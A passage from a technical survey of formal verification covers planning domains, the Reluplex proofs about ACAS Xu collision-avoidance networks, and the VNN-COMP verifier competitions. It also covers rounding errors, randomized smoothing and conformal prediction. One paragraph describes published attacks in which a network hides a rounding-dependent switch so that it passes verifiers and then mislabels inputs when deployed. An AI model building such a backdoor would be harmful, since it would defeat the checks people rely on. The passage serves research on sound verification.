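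A sequence that no planner would return can also reveal a real fault. In the rover example, the run that uplinked first could not have led to a complete experiment, because the battery would have been too low for drilling. By Shrinah and Eder's definition, the run was invalid if the goal was to both drill and uplink. But the missing buffer condition was still an error, because if the battery starts at 85 units, the model without that condition permits a complete plan that uplinks first, as the table of power levels shows. Their method would have found the two faults in the opposite order, first the unreachable goal and then, after the battery repair, the early uplink.

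### Proving that no plan exists

Later researchers put durations and fractions back into the search. Cimatti, Micheli and Roveri, in *Validating Domains and Plans for Temporal Planning* (2017), translate a domain model into temporal logic with rational numbers and pass it to the model checker nuXmv. They propose routine checks that a modelling tool could run automatically, such as whether each action can ever start and whether two actions can ever run at once. For these checks the verifier may assume any initial state, so if it finds that something is impossible, the result holds for every starting point.

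Their tool proved that the actions could start in all the domains of a 2014 planning competition, but Cimatti and colleagues report that it could not handle full planning problems of competition size. The general problem is also undecidable when numbers are unbounded, so no program can settle every case.

An engineer who wants to rule out a bad event can make that event the goal of a planning problem and try to prove that the problem has no solution. It is easy to check that a plan works, since a small program can go through its steps. It is much harder to check a claim that no plan exists, because the evidence may be enormous and the search program may contain bugs. Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, address this in three stages:

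1. A translator turns the planning problem, including durations and whole-number quantities, into timed automata.
2. An ordinary model checker searches the automata and writes a certificate, a record of why they cannot reach the goal.
3. A separate program checks the certificate.

The first and third programs have correctness proofs in Isabelle, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The main theorem about the translator is that every valid plan has a matching run of the automata, so if no run reaches the goal, no plan does. This is the over-approximation property that Havelund and colleagues had not proved for MAP. The second program, the model checker, needs no proof because the third would reject a bad certificate.

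The translator and its proofs take up about 43,000 lines. Claude models wrote over 99% of the 15,800 lines that deal with numerical quantities. Isabelle checks proofs the same way whoever wrote them, so this does not make the proofs less reliable. People still have to check that the definitions mean what they should. They must also trust some unverified parts, mainly the program that reads the problem and the one that expands general action templates into concrete actions.

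Wang and Abdulaziz tried their system on 397 problems, allowing 30 minutes and 48 gigabytes of memory for each. It proved 75 of them unsolvable. UPPAAL proved 66 and nuXmv 146, both without verified certificates. Some of the failures were on problems with very simple proofs. In one group of problems, a person must mend fuses in a dark cellar by the light of matches, and each match lasts long enough to mend two fuses, so three matches are not enough for seven fuses. No tool in the comparison solved more than three of the nine problems in this group, because they all searched through the combinations instead of using this counting argument.

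Domain models also change over time, and an engineer may want to know whether a revised version still does the same job. *D-VAL* uses a method proved sound and complete to determine whether two domain models can solve the same set of problems, whatever objects those problems contain. Showing this would not be enough to carry a safety proof over from the old model to the new one, since the two could solve the same problems with different plans.

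Checking only the plans that a planner makes takes less work. *SafeInferCom* (2026) describes a monitor that checks robot plans while an AI model is still generating them. The monitor's guarantee is only relative to the task description it receives, so it does not cover anything the description omits. This limitation is more serious when language models write the descriptions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that on one benchmark, most of what they wrote was well formed, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of it had the right meaning.

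## ACAS Xu: proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

People wrote the rules that Remote Agent and Aspen followed, so an engineer could translate them for a model checker. A neural network has no such rules, and its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numbers that a training program has adjusted. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University proved properties of networks with about 13,000 of these numbers each that hold across whole ranges of inputs. The networks were prototypes for telling an unmanned aircraft when to turn away from another aircraft.

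### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. Each second it gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The choice depends on seven quantities:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
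- the direction in which the intruder lies
- the intruder's heading
- the speed of the aircraft itself
- the intruder's speed
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The designers first stored the advice in a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a grid of 120 million points with a score for each advisory at each point. These 600 million numbers take up over 2 gigabytes, which is too much for certified aircraft computers. The researchers wanted to stay below 120 megabytes. They trained a single network to reproduce the scores in 2.4 megabytes, but it took 50 times as long as the table to produce an advisory. They then replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of the five possible previous advisories and nine values of the vertical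 time. Each small network takes the other five quantities as inputs and returns five scores.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the small networks did about as well as the table. Near mid-air collisions occurred in 1.45 of every 10,000 encounters with the networks and 1.47 with the table. The networks gave fewer alerts but reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often.

The table is easier to check completely than the network, though. It treats an input between grid points as the nearest point, so a computer could check all 120 million points. The network calculates scores for every input, so it could give a wrong advisory for an input between any two that a tester has tried.

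### Why case splitting works

The networks that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, verified have 300 units each, in six layers. A unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a fixed weight and adds up the results and a constant. It then applies a function called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

If the sum is positive, the unit is active and outputs the sum unchanged, and if it is negative, the unit is inactive and outputs 0. Once a verifier fixes which units are active, it can replace each ReLU with either the sum or 0, leaving a linear function, which only multiplies the inputs by constants and adds. When an input changes enough to switch a unit on or off, a different linear function applies. The network is therefore piecewise linear, like a surface made of flat panels.

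A network with two units shows how to use this. Let

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

The claim is that f never exceeds 1. There are two cases:

- If x ≥ 0, the first unit returns x and the second returns 0, so f(x) = x, which is at most 1.
- If x ≤ 0, the first unit returns 0 and the second returns −x, so f(x) = −x, which is also at most 1.

These two lines prove the claim for infinitely many inputs. Tracking ranges alone would not prove it, because each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so the range for the sum would be 0 to 2. As with x − x, tracking ranges leaves out the connection between the two terms, which here is that only one unit can be above 0 at a time.

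### The number of cases

Every extra unit can double the number of cases. With 300 units, there are 2^300 combinations of active and inactive units, or about 2 × 10^90. Most of them may be impossible for any real input, but the verifier has to determine which.

Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide, for a given ReLU network and linear limits on its inputs and outputs, whether any input meets all the limits. Checking a proposed input is easy, because one can run the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause holds. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a ReLU can compute this clause:

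1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

The result is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. The network adds the results for all clauses, and the output limit requires the total to equal the number of clauses. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and so on every problem in the class NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

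The proof also has to exclude inputs such as a = 0.5, which are neither true nor false. The extra units that Katz and colleagues add for this purpose do not exclude 0.5, but the function f above can be used to do so. If a lies between 0 and 1, f(a − ½) equals ½ only when a is 0 or 1, so the network can compute f(a − ½) and the limits can require it to be ½.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. It does not rule out a quick proof for a particular network, and Reluplex depends on this.

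### How Reluplex postpones the splitting

The simplex method is a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and limits. It can handle everything in these networks except the ReLUs. One could split on every unit and run the simplex method on each case, but that means up to 2^300 runs. Reluplex splits only when it has to. To prove a property, it searches for an input that violates it:

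1. It gives each unit two variables, p for the sum before the ReLU and q for the output after it. All variables start at 0.
2. It uses the simplex method to bring every variable within its limits, ignoring the connection between p and q.
3. If some unit's q is not equal to ReLU(p), it changes one of the two to fit the other. This may push other variables outside their limits, in which case it repeats step 2.
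4. If it has tried to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem into one case with p ≥ 0 and another with p ≤ 0.
5. Along the way, it uses the equations to tighten the limits on each variable. If the limits show that a unit must be active, or must be inactive, that unit needs no split.

Reluplex has found a counterexample if all the equations, limits and ReLUs hold at once, and has shown that none exists if every case ends in a contradiction.

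Katz and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on the network f. They look for an x between 0 and 1 for which the output y is at least 0.5. The equations are p₁ = x, p₂ = −x and y = q₁ + q₂.

| Step | x | p₁ | q₁ | p₂ | q₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise y to 0.5, and q₁ with it | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Repair the first ReLU by raising p₁ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
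| Restore p₁ = x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Restore p₂ = −x | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row everything fits, so x = 0.5 is an answer, and the search needed no split.

Proving that f never exceeds 1 takes one split. If p₁ ≥ 0, then x ≥ 0, so p₂ ≤ 0 and the second unit returns 0. The output is then x, which cannot exceed 1. The other case is symmetric. Splitting on one unit therefore settles both units. Similarly, in the larger aircraft networks, splitting on about 10% of the units often settled all the rest.

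Katz and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound and complete, but their program uses rounded arithmetic for speed. It measures the accumulated error every 5,000 simplex steps and rebuilds its equations if the error exceeds one millionth. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee soundness, so the 2017 results are, strictly speaking, slightly weaker than proofs.

### Ten properties

Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of the ACAS Xu prototypes, some on a single network and others on most or all of the 45. In these networks, the best advisory is the one with the lowest score.

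| Situation | Required behaviour | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out | 4.6 days |
| 2. Same as 1 | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 7.8 hours |
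| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying the same way but slower | Never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | Proved for 1 | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far away | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | Timed out on 1 | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Violated by 1 | 11 hours |
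| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right" | "Strong left" | Proved for 1 | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, different network from 6 | "Clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 | 5.5 hours |

The runs that finished took about ten days of computing in total. For property 3, Reluplex averaged about 1,200 splits per network, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 combinations.

The networks violated properties 2 and 8. Katz and colleagues decided that the violations of property 2 were acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn, they can give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The fault was in the specification. Property 8 exposed a real error, an input on which the network disagreed with the table it was meant to reproduce. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain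 the network.

The plain descriptions in the table make the properties sound broader than they are. Property 3 covers only intruders 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and almost exactly head-on, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. At a combined speed of over 1,900 feet per second, they will meet or pass in less than a second. The proof shows that the networks do not report "clear of conflict" at that point, when a turn of 3 degrees per second could hardly help, but it does not cover the same two aircraft ten seconds earlier. Property 5 covers only intruders whose heading is within 0.3 degrees of the opposite direction. Property 7 covers every distance, direction and speed in the network's range, but it is the one single-network property that Reluplex could not settle.

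Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could change the advisory. They took five arbitrary inputs to one network and tried five sizes of change. At the largest size, they proved for three of the five inputs that no change altered the advisory. Each proof took up to four hours. Proving the same for all inputs at once requires comparing two copies of the network, which doubles the number of units, and they managed this only on small networks.

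### From days to seconds

The ACAS Xu networks are now a standard benchmark in a yearly competition for verification tools. The benchmark uses the same ten properties but checks the first four on all 45 networks, which makes 186 problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The tools proved the property in 139 problems and found counterexamples in the other 47. The solved problems include the five on which Reluplex had timed out.

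A tool called nnenum took between one and two seconds on each of the first problems in the published results. α,β-CROWN took about eight seconds on each, about six of which were start-up time. Reluplex had needed an average of 2.7 hours per network for property 1. Part of the gain comes from hardware, since nnenum ran on a machine with 64 virtual processors and α,β-CROWN used a graphics chip. Better algorithms also contribute, since the leading tools combine case splitting with bound propagation, a fast way to estimate the range of each unit's output.

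MathWorks has turned the benchmark into a tutorial, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, which takes users of its commercial software through all the properties. Researchers also still build on the original algorithm. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), for example, adapts it to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. The ACAS Xu networks have only 300 units each, so the faster times do not show how well the tools would work on much larger networks.

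### One evaluation at a time

Each proof covers one network computing one set of scores from one set of inputs. But an encounter lasts many seconds. Both aircraft move after each advisory, and the next advisory may come from a different one of the 45 networks. The ten properties do not describe how the aircraft move, so the aircraft could still collide even if all ten held. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the advisories avoids collisions. That requires a proof about the closed loop, in which the controller and its surroundings affect each other at every step.

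The proofs also leave out the software around the networks. Sensors are imperfect, so ACAS Xu, as Julian and colleagues describe it, considers several possible positions of the intruder, averages the scores according to how likely each position is, and picks the best average. This can undo a proof about the network. Suppose two positions are equally likely and the scores are as follows, with the lowest being best:

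| | Weak left | Clear of conflict | Weak right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First position | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Second position | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 5 | 2 | 5 |

"Clear of conflict" has the best average score, even though it is not the best advisory at either position. So even if a network never prefers "clear of conflict" in some range of inputs, as property 3 requires, the system could still choose it there. Property 5 is safer in this respect, because if "strong right" has the lowest score at every position considered, it also has the lowest average.

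The designers can also adjust the scores after the network calculates them, for instance to stop a strong turn from ending too early. A proof about the final advisory would have to account for these adjustments.

### What aviation regulators have asked for

Aircraft equipment needs approval from a certification authority. Existing standards for aircraft software do not fit trained networks well, because data rather than written requirements determine what a network does. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began to address this in a joint report with the company Daedalean. EASA called the report a first major step in defining "learning assurance", its process for making trained components trustworthy enough to approve.

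EASA then examined formal methods in ForMuLA, a project with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace that reported in 2023. EASA concluded that formal methods can help show that a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended, for key objectives in its machine learning guidance. EASA thus accepts formal proofs as possible evidence but does not require them. The project's example was also much less critical than collision avoidance. The network estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing will last, for planning maintenance on the ground.

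For the verification competition, Collins has contributed three networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components. Some properties require the estimate to stay nearly the same when sensor readings change slightly, and others require it to stay within an expected range. Kaulen and colleagues report that six tools solved all 62 of these problems in 2025, proving 39 and finding counterexamples for 23. In the same report, Collins says that assessing the correctness and robustness of trained models is a crucial step in showing that they have no unintended functions.

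Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September 2026 EASA was still moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration is developing its own policies, which overlap with EASA's but differ in places, so a manufacturer may have to satisfy two sets of rules for the same network.

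## Image classifiers and the yearly verification competition

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs with a physical meaning, so engineers could describe a situation such as "intruder straight ahead and approaching" as ranges of those inputs. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels gives a classifier 3,072 inputs, one for the brightness of each of three colours in each pixel, and nobody knows how to describe "every picture of a cat" as limits on those numbers. Researchers usually prove a narrower property called local robustness, which means that every image within a stated distance of a given image gets the same label as that image.

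The usual measure of distance is the largest change to any single input. If x is the given image, x′ an altered one and ε the limit, the specification is

if |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every input i, then label(x′) = label(x).

Brightness normally has 256 levels, and a common choice of ε is 1/255 of the full scale, which lets every value move up or down by one level. Nobody would notice such a change, but it allows up to 3^3072 different images, a number with 1,466 digits. Some of these images may be adversarial examples, which are altered slightly so that the network mislabels them.

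A classifier computes a score for each label and returns the highest-scoring label. To prove local robustness, a verifier must show that the original label's score exceeds every other label's score on every allowed image.

### Bounding a network with straight lines

Reluplex worked through cases exactly and reached its limit at about 300 units, while image classifiers can have many thousands. Bound propagation needs less computation. It takes the whole set of allowed inputs through the network layer by layer and computes bounds that contain every possible output. These bounds are an over-approximation, meaning they may also include outputs the network cannot produce.

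How many false alarms this causes depends on the kind of limit. Take the small network from the last section,

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

The interval bounds method, which tracks only the range of each unit, again gives a maximum of 2, although the true maximum is 1.

Linear bounds keep x in the formula. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which passes through 0 at z = −1 and through 1 at z = 1. Putting x and −x in place of z gives

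ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2.

When the verifier adds the two lines, x cancels and the total is exactly 1. This proves the claim without the case split that Reluplex needed.

### Splitting when the lines are too loose

Straight lines are not always enough. Consider

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − ½), again for x between −1 and 1.

This function is 0 for negative x, rises to ½ at x = ½ and then stays there. Because the second unit is subtracted, an upper bound on g needs a line that lies below that unit. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies below ReLU(z), so

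g(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − ½).

With α = 0, the right-hand side reaches 1. With α = ½, it equals ¾ everywhere, and no other α does better, so this bound can't prove a specification that requires g to stay below 0.6.

Branch and bound deals with such cases by splitting the problem into parts and bounding each part again:

- If x ≥ 0, the first unit returns x. With α = 1, the bound becomes x − (x − ½) = ½.
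- If x ≤ 0, both units return 0.

So g never exceeds ½, and the specification holds. A verifier keeps splitting any part whose bound is too loose, and stops if it finds a counterexample. For ReLU networks this procedure is complete, because after enough splits every unit is fixed and the network is linear in each part. Good bounds let the verifier discard most parts early.

A team at the University of Illinois leads the development of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines the two techniques. The α is the slope in the example above, and each undecided unit has its own. The program improves all the slopes together by gradient ascent, a method of repeated small adjustments.

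Its β handles the splits. In a deep network, knowing that a unit is active does not give a simple range for the inputs, so the verifier uses that fact by adding βz to an upper bound, where z is the unit's sum and β is not negative. The bound stays valid in the part where z is positive, because the added term can only raise it there. A well-chosen β still lowers the bound's maximum over the whole input range, because the term lowers the bound where z is negative. These steps are matrix arithmetic, so a graphics chip can process many parts at once.

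### The 2025 competition

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition that includes the ACAS Xu benchmark, began in 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related problems. The organisers run the tools on rented machines of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing if it gives no answer. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its score only if more than 15 guesses in 16 are right. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

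Seven tools finished the 2025 competition. It had 16 regular benchmarks, each chosen by at least half of the participants, and 9 extended ones. α,β-CROWN won on the regular benchmarks with 1,566.9 points out of 1,600. Kaulen and colleagues' results for each benchmark show that it solved 2,575 of about 2,700 problems, and that all 124 it left unsolved concerned image classifiers.

The largest network was VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and α,β-CROWN settled all 18 problems about it. But α,β-CROWN left 71 of 200 problems unsolved on two networks that sort small photographs into 100 categories, though each has fewer than 4 million parameters. Network size is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. The number of units that the allowed changes can switch on or off probably matters more, and some of the VGG-16 problems allow only a single pixel to change.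 The organisers of the 100-category benchmark had removed the images that simple bound propagation could settle, so the share of unsolved problems would be lower for ordinary images.

SobolBox, which came last, cannot verify a specification because it only samples inputs. It tries many inputs, searches near those that gave the most extreme outputs, and reports the specification as satisfied if it finds no violation. In a benchmark of 1,080 problems about small sentence classifiers, α,β-CROWN proved 433 and found counterexamples to the other 647. SobolBox reported at least 795 as satisfied, so at least 362 of those results were wrong.

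### The position in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results, from July 2026, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The competition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended benchmarks. The table shows scores on the regular benchmarks for both years. Its last column shows the number of wrong answers in 2026, including claims of a violation without a valid counterexample.

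| Tool | 2025 (maximum 1,600) | 2026 (maximum 2,400) | Wrong answers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2,278.6 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 94 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 1 |
| Bright | – | 1,000.5 | 0 |
| n2v | – | 984.5 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | – | 665.3 | 14 |
| ACT | – | 650.3 | 10 |
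| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 | 2 |
| Agate | – | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, or 94%. Nearly all the rest involved networks that process or generate images, including 77 about small vision transformers. VGG-16 was still the largest network, and the tool again settled all 18 problems about it.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, was new and gave no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

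SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for a counterexample, then tries bound propagation, and never splits a problem into subproblems. It solved 1,551 problems, nearly half of the total, so the leading tools gain much of their advantage on the remaining, harder problems.

Some networks are much easier to verify than others because their developers trained them to have tight bounds. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in 10 categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories.

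| Images | Largest change | Network | Correct | Correct and proved robust | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

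Training for provability lowers accuracy. Ordinary classifiers label well over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 83.5% for the standard network in the first row. Even if every timeout would have ended in a proof given more time, this network would still have counterexamples within two brightness levels for about 11% of all test images, despite labelling those images correctly. The wide network in the second row is more accurate but has fewer proofs, possibly only because α,β-CROWN ran out of time more often.

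### When the deployed network rounds differently

Most verifiers reason about exact arithmetic, but computers round. The common 32-bit number format holds about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. The order of operations then changes the result:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

A network adds up long lists of numbers, and different chips and software libraries add them in different orders. Because of rounding, the order can change the result. A malicious developer could hide a sum in a network that equals 1 in exact arithmetic but comes out as 0 when added in certain orders, and use it as a switch. The network would behave properly when the result is 1 and mislabel images when it is 0.

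Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) carried out attacks of this type in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic on the computer where they run, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the network's exact output, from practical soundness, which concerns the output the deployed computer produces. They argue that practical soundness takes much more computing to achieve.

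These networks were sabotaged. In a network that hasn't been tampered with, rounding errors are usually tiny compared with the gap between the scores, so they should matter only for images very close to the boundary between two labels. But searches for counterexamples often end up near that boundary. In 2025 the competition's organisers found that some counterexamples broke the specification on one machine and satisfied it on another, even though nobody had tampered with the networks.

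The competition organisers scored the 2025 results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. One benchmark contains problems with hidden counterexamples, to catch unsound verifiers. α,β-CROWN returned counterexamples for all of the benchmark's 50 problems, while CORA reported proofs for 18 of them. Under the strict rule, both tools kept their points. With the tolerance, all 18 of CORA's proofs counted as wrong, and it lost 2,700 points.

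For 2026, the organisers required a counterexample's input to stay exactly within the specification's limits, and they computed the network's output in one fixed software environment. If that output violates the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but its counterexample can't discredit another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results still depend on the chosen environment.

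### Errors in the verifiers themselves

Rounding can also cause errors in the verifier's own calculation. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, a 2025 paper, demonstrates this on a network with two weights. The network scores two labels by multiplying its input x by a tiny positive number and by the negative of that number, then returns the label with the higher score. The label changes when x crosses 0, so an input of 0 is not robust at all. An earlier certifier calculated how fast the gap between the scores can change as x changes. Rounding turned the answer into 0, which would mean that no change to the input could alter the label.

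Some verifiers have bugs. Agate's 955 wrong answers in 2026 came at least partly from a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which placed second in 2025, gave 94 wrong answers in 2026, 86 of them on the sentence classifiers. To catch such errors, one benchmark turns 3-SAT problems with known answers into networks, much as the proof that verification is NP-complete does.

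Other errors are hard to detect because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They reject a proof only if some other tool finds a counterexample. In 2026 ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer problems, and no other tool reported more than 123. ACT got full marks, but the benchmark's designers had already removed most of the images with counterexamples, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, which makes the result hard to trust.

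### Safe rounding and proofs that others can check

A verifier can keep rounding errors in its own calculations from invalidating its bounds by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say that their tool is sound under rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. But these bounds still describe the output the network would produce in exact arithmetic, which can differ from its output when deployed. This is why Szász and colleagues say that interval analysis lacks practical soundness.

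One way to account for the deployed network's rounding is to verify its program code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) does this with a benchmark of 912 problems, written in C, that specify how every operation rounds. Its networks have up to 170,000 parameters, about 1/800 as many as VGG-16. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same gap using a limit on how fast a network's outputs can change as its input changes. One remedy for bugs in a verifier is to prove it correct, as the 2025 certifier paper does. On the two-weight network, that certifier returns a tiny but positive rate of change instead of 0.

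Another remedy is to check the verifier's certificates with a separate program, as Wang and Abdulaziz did for planning problems. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a checker for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. It relies on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about sets of linear inequalities that no numbers can satisfy. Multiplying the inequalities in any such set by suitable non-negative numbers and adding them up gives an obvious contradiction. For example, x ≥ 0.6 and −x ≥ −0.5 add up to 0 ≥ 0.1. Finding the multipliers may take hours, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. A certificate for a whole network needs one such contradiction for each part of the case split, and the checker must also confirm that the parts cover every case.

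VNN-COMP does not yet require certificates, which Ladner and colleagues call a longer-term goal. For now, accepting its proofs means trusting the verifiers. A certificate would expose a bug in a verifier, but not a difference between exact arithmetic and the deployed computer's arithmetic.

### Randomized smoothing

Statistical methods can handle larger networks because they only need to run the network, not analyse it. One of them, randomized smoothing, still gives a guarantee that covers the worst change to the input within a given distance.

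It replaces the original classifier with a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to the image many times and returns the label that the network gives most often. The noise is Gaussian (it follows the bell curve) with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies, and p is above ½, the smoothed label cannot change within the distance

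R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a share p of the bell curve lies. Distance now means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The formula works because moving the image slightly moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so most of the old cloud overlaps the new one. A label that wins nearly all the votes therefore keeps its majority unless the cloud moves far.

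p can't be computed exactly, so it has to be estimated from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then by the 3/n bound p is at least 0.99997 with 95% confidence, which gives R = 4.0σ. Getting the same label on a million noisy copies raises R only to 4.5σ. With σ equal to a quarter of the brightness scale, an R of 4.0σ covers a change of about four brightness levels to every value in a CIFAR-10 image.

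The bound holds even against an attacker, because an attacker can choose the image but the classifier's operator chooses the noise.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not the network inside it. At 95% confidence, up to one certificate in twenty may be false, though more samples can make false certificates rarer. The network has to recognise very grainy pictures, which lowers its accuracy, and it must run many times to produce each answer.

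### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a weaker guarantee but requires almost no assumptions about the network. Suppose a tester makes 999 random changes to an image within the allowed distance and each time records the margin, which is how far the original label's score is above the next best. If she makes one more random change in the same way, all 1,000 margins are equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance that the new margin is below all the others is at most 1 in 1,000. If the lowest of the 999 is positive, she can predict that the label will stay the same. On average over repeated trials, her prediction that the new margin will be at least as high as the lowest of the 999 will fail at most once in a thousand times.

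The guarantee covers only random changes. An attacker looks for the worst change, and random ones may almost never come close to it, as with the one harmful combination among 2^40 in the first section.

NNV includes a method for large networks, based on conformal prediction, that its developers say provides only probabilistic guarantees. In 2025 NNV declared 190 of the 200 images in the 100-category benchmark robust, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29. At least 19 images must therefore be in both groups, and with the small tolerance the organisers counted exactly 19 of NNV's answers as wrong. Kaulen and colleagues do not say which method NNV used there, but one would expect errors like these from conformal prediction.

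### Chosen images are still a sample

Even a flawless proof of local robustness covers only images close to one given image. There are 256^3072 possible images of CIFAR-10's size. If a verifier proved robustness at 8/255 around 10,000 of them, the proofs would cover at most about one image in 10^3614. This fraction exaggerates the problem because most of the other images are meaningless noise, but they also include nearly every photograph that anyone will take in future. Even moving a picture sideways by one pixel usually changes some values by far more than eight levels, so the proof doesn't cover the moved picture.

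No useful classifier can be proved robust around every image. If a picture of a cat is changed into a picture of a dog one brightness level at a time, the label has to change at some step, and the images just before and after that step differ by only one level. A verifier could check each new photograph as it arrives, but this would show only that the label is stable, not that it is correct.

The percentages in the table of Kaulen's networks are therefore statistical estimates, although each proof behind them covers a whole set of images. The first network's 66.0% comes from 10,000 test images and should hold to within about one percentage point for new images that resemble the test set.

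Some benchmarks describe more natural changes than a change in brightness. One covers movements of a camera in a room, but only movements of the order of a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, and the proof covers only the versions that this network can produce.

The cersyve benchmark's specification covers a system's entire bounded state space, not just the regions around chosen examples. Ladner and colleagues report that its designers say most other benchmarks do not cover the whole space. Its networks belong to control systems with only two to six inputs, and in 2026 three tools solved all 12 of its problems.

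## Neural controllers and the physical systems they steer

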